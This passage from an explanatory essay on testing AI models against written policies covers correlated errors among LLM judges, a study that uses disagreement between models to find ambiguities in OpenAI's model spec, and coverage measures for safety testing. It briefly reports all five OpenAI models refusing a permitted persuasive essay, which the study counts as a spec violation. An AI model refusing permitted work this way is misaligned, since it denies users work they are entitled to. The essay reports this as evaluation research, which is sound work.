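A panel of judges therefore provides less evidence than its size suggests. The formula for the value of repeated runs also gives the number of independent judges a panel is worth, if ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

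*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included newer models. The table shows three of its panels, which chose the better response in each of the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
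| Six frontier models and five small open ones | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges in the middle row made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even though they come from three different companies. Using judges from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independence. Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the first panel's judges are far more independent but much less accurate, even allowing for ties, which count as errors. The mixed panel did slightly worse than the three frontier judges here but better on a second dataset (71.3% against 68.0%). Some of the measured overlap may come from wrong or debatable reference answers, which make several good judges appear to err together.

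People may add more independent evidence than another model does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds that their errors have an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

*MANTRA* provides some contrary evidence. Its researchers inspected 297 cases and found no mistake that GPT-5.4 had made in both the checks and the model of the procedure. If the cases were independent and the researchers missed nothing, this would put the rate of shared mistakes below about 1%. Neither assumption is safe, because cases from the same passages share a procedure, and the eye-drops example, whose printed check doesn't match the quoted passage, suggests that the researchers could overlook an error.

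The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the other studies, which mostly compare models doing the same task. *MANTRA*'s checks and its model of the procedure have different forms, so a careless omission in one is unlikely to recur in the other, although a misunderstanding of the manual could affect both. A tester can apply this by having one model write a formula and another write a table of outcomes.

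Many checking procedures have people review only the cases where the models disagree, so reviewers can catch an error the models share only if they also read a sample of the cases where the models agree.

### Questions the policy leaves open

Some policies mention a situation without settling how to handle it, because two instructions conflict or a vague phrase allows several readings. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement between models to find such cases in OpenAI's model spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave.

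The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty. They drew 150,000 random pairs, and three models wrote requests that forced a choice between each pair's two values. In one request, a user wants to tell the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Other versions gave the user a strong opinion in favour of one value. This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios, from which the researchers selected a varied set of 300,000.

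Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the researchers used these scales to score the responses. They calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores on each of a request's two values and took the larger as the measure of disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

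To connect disagreement between models with the spec, Zhang and colleagues had three judges read each response from the five OpenAI models alongside the full spec and decide by majority whether it complied. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. Responses also counted as failures if the judges found their compliance ambiguous. The researchers reason that if the spec were clear, at least one of several very different responses would probably comply, so five failures suggest a problem in the spec.

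Zhang and colleagues then read examples and found conflicts of this kind. Some requests for risky information could have a legitimate research purpose, so refusing violated the instruction to assume good intentions and answering violated the restrictions on harmful content. Other requests involved instructions whose wording had several defensible readings. For example, two models took different positions on charging lower prices in poorer regions, and the judges found that both violated the instruction to "assume an objective point of view".

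The 9.7% figure depends heavily on the judges, whose agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.42). It rises to 49.4% if a single judge's objection counts as a failure. One judge, o3, was also one of the five models tested. In most high-disagreement scenarios at least one model complied, so disagreement is more useful for choosing which scenarios to read than for deciding whether the policy text is at fault.

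Agreement between models doesn't rule out a problem either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation of the spec's instruction to present any point on a spectrum of opinion, but a search for disagreement between models would have missed it. In another scenario, every model refused to explain how to build a firearm for self-defence. All the responses complied with the spec, but only some suggested safe alternatives, and the judges had no basis in the spec for preferring these more helpful responses.

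The shop could give several models its refund policy and ask each about a kettle that failed after six years, or a jacket received as a present. If their answers differ, the tester should ask the shop for a ruling before adding the case to the suite, because a majority answer doesn't establish what the shop intended. Even if the answers all match, the shop may want a different one.

### Whether coverage predicts failures

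Even with a complete policy and correct rules, a suite with higher coverage may not find more failures. In a 2014 experiment, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and used mutants to measure how well each suite found faults. Among suites with the same number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with effectiveness. In a 2020 reply, Holmes and others argued that holding the size fixed was a mistake, because it produces suites unlike those that testers build when they aim for coverage. A larger suite usually has higher coverage and finds more failures, so a policy tester comparing suites has to account for size without restricting the comparison to unrealistic suites.

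In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the tests covered about 95% to 99% of the lines in both of the settings described above, but one setting detected far more faults. The number of tests didn't explain the difference either. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most, because the other tests more often ran the faulty behaviour with a wrong expected result. A refund suite could likewise include the broken toaster and still miss the error because that case is labelled "no refund".

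Researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside the network. A neuron is a unit that outputs a number for each input, and the simplest measure is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined seven coverage measures on models from BERT to a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. They slightly altered text inputs that a model handled correctly, producing some versions that caused errors and some that did not. Adding the error-causing versions to a test suite raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding the harmless ones.

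The measures were better at detecting variety. They gave higher scores to a wider spread of inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and to a more even balance of categories in 30. Creating new tests with coverage as a guide raised the yield of error-causing inputs only slightly, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction.

In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make internal coverage more relevant to safety. They ran 100 harmful prompts through a model and extracted the 64 main directions in which its internal states varied. Their six measures count, for example, how many of these directions a test suite activates strongly and how many pairs it activates together. Adding harmless, irrelevant prompts to suites from two safety benchmarks raised an average of older neuron-level measures by 21.56% on the first and 43.26% on the second. RACC's average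 rose by only 0.76% on the first. On the second, adding prompts that had broken the model's safeguards raised RACC's average by 17.89% and the neuron-level average by 12.89%, which was less than the irrelevant prompts had raised the neuron-level average.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters. RACC also depends on the initial 100 prompts. If those prompts omit a type of harm, RACC may have no direction that represents it, which is the same problem that arises when a policy omits gifts.

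These findings apply only partly to coverage of a policy text. An irrelevant message, such as a request for a poem, can activate new neurons, but it can't raise MC/DC of the refund formula because it has no purchase date or defect. A gap in the formula's coverage also shows which case is missing, such as the broken toaster, whereas an inactive neuron has no known connection with any rule.

Both kinds of coverage record which inputs a tester has tried, and neither measures how likely the system is to fail on them. The guarantees of a text-based criterion hold for systems that consistently follow some wrong version of the formula. A language model may instead fail because a customer's message is long or quotes somebody else's complaint, even in cases that the suite already covers. The comparison of methods proposed in the last section could also show how well coverage predicts such failures,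 if some of the assistants had such faults and the shop recorded each suite's size and coverage.
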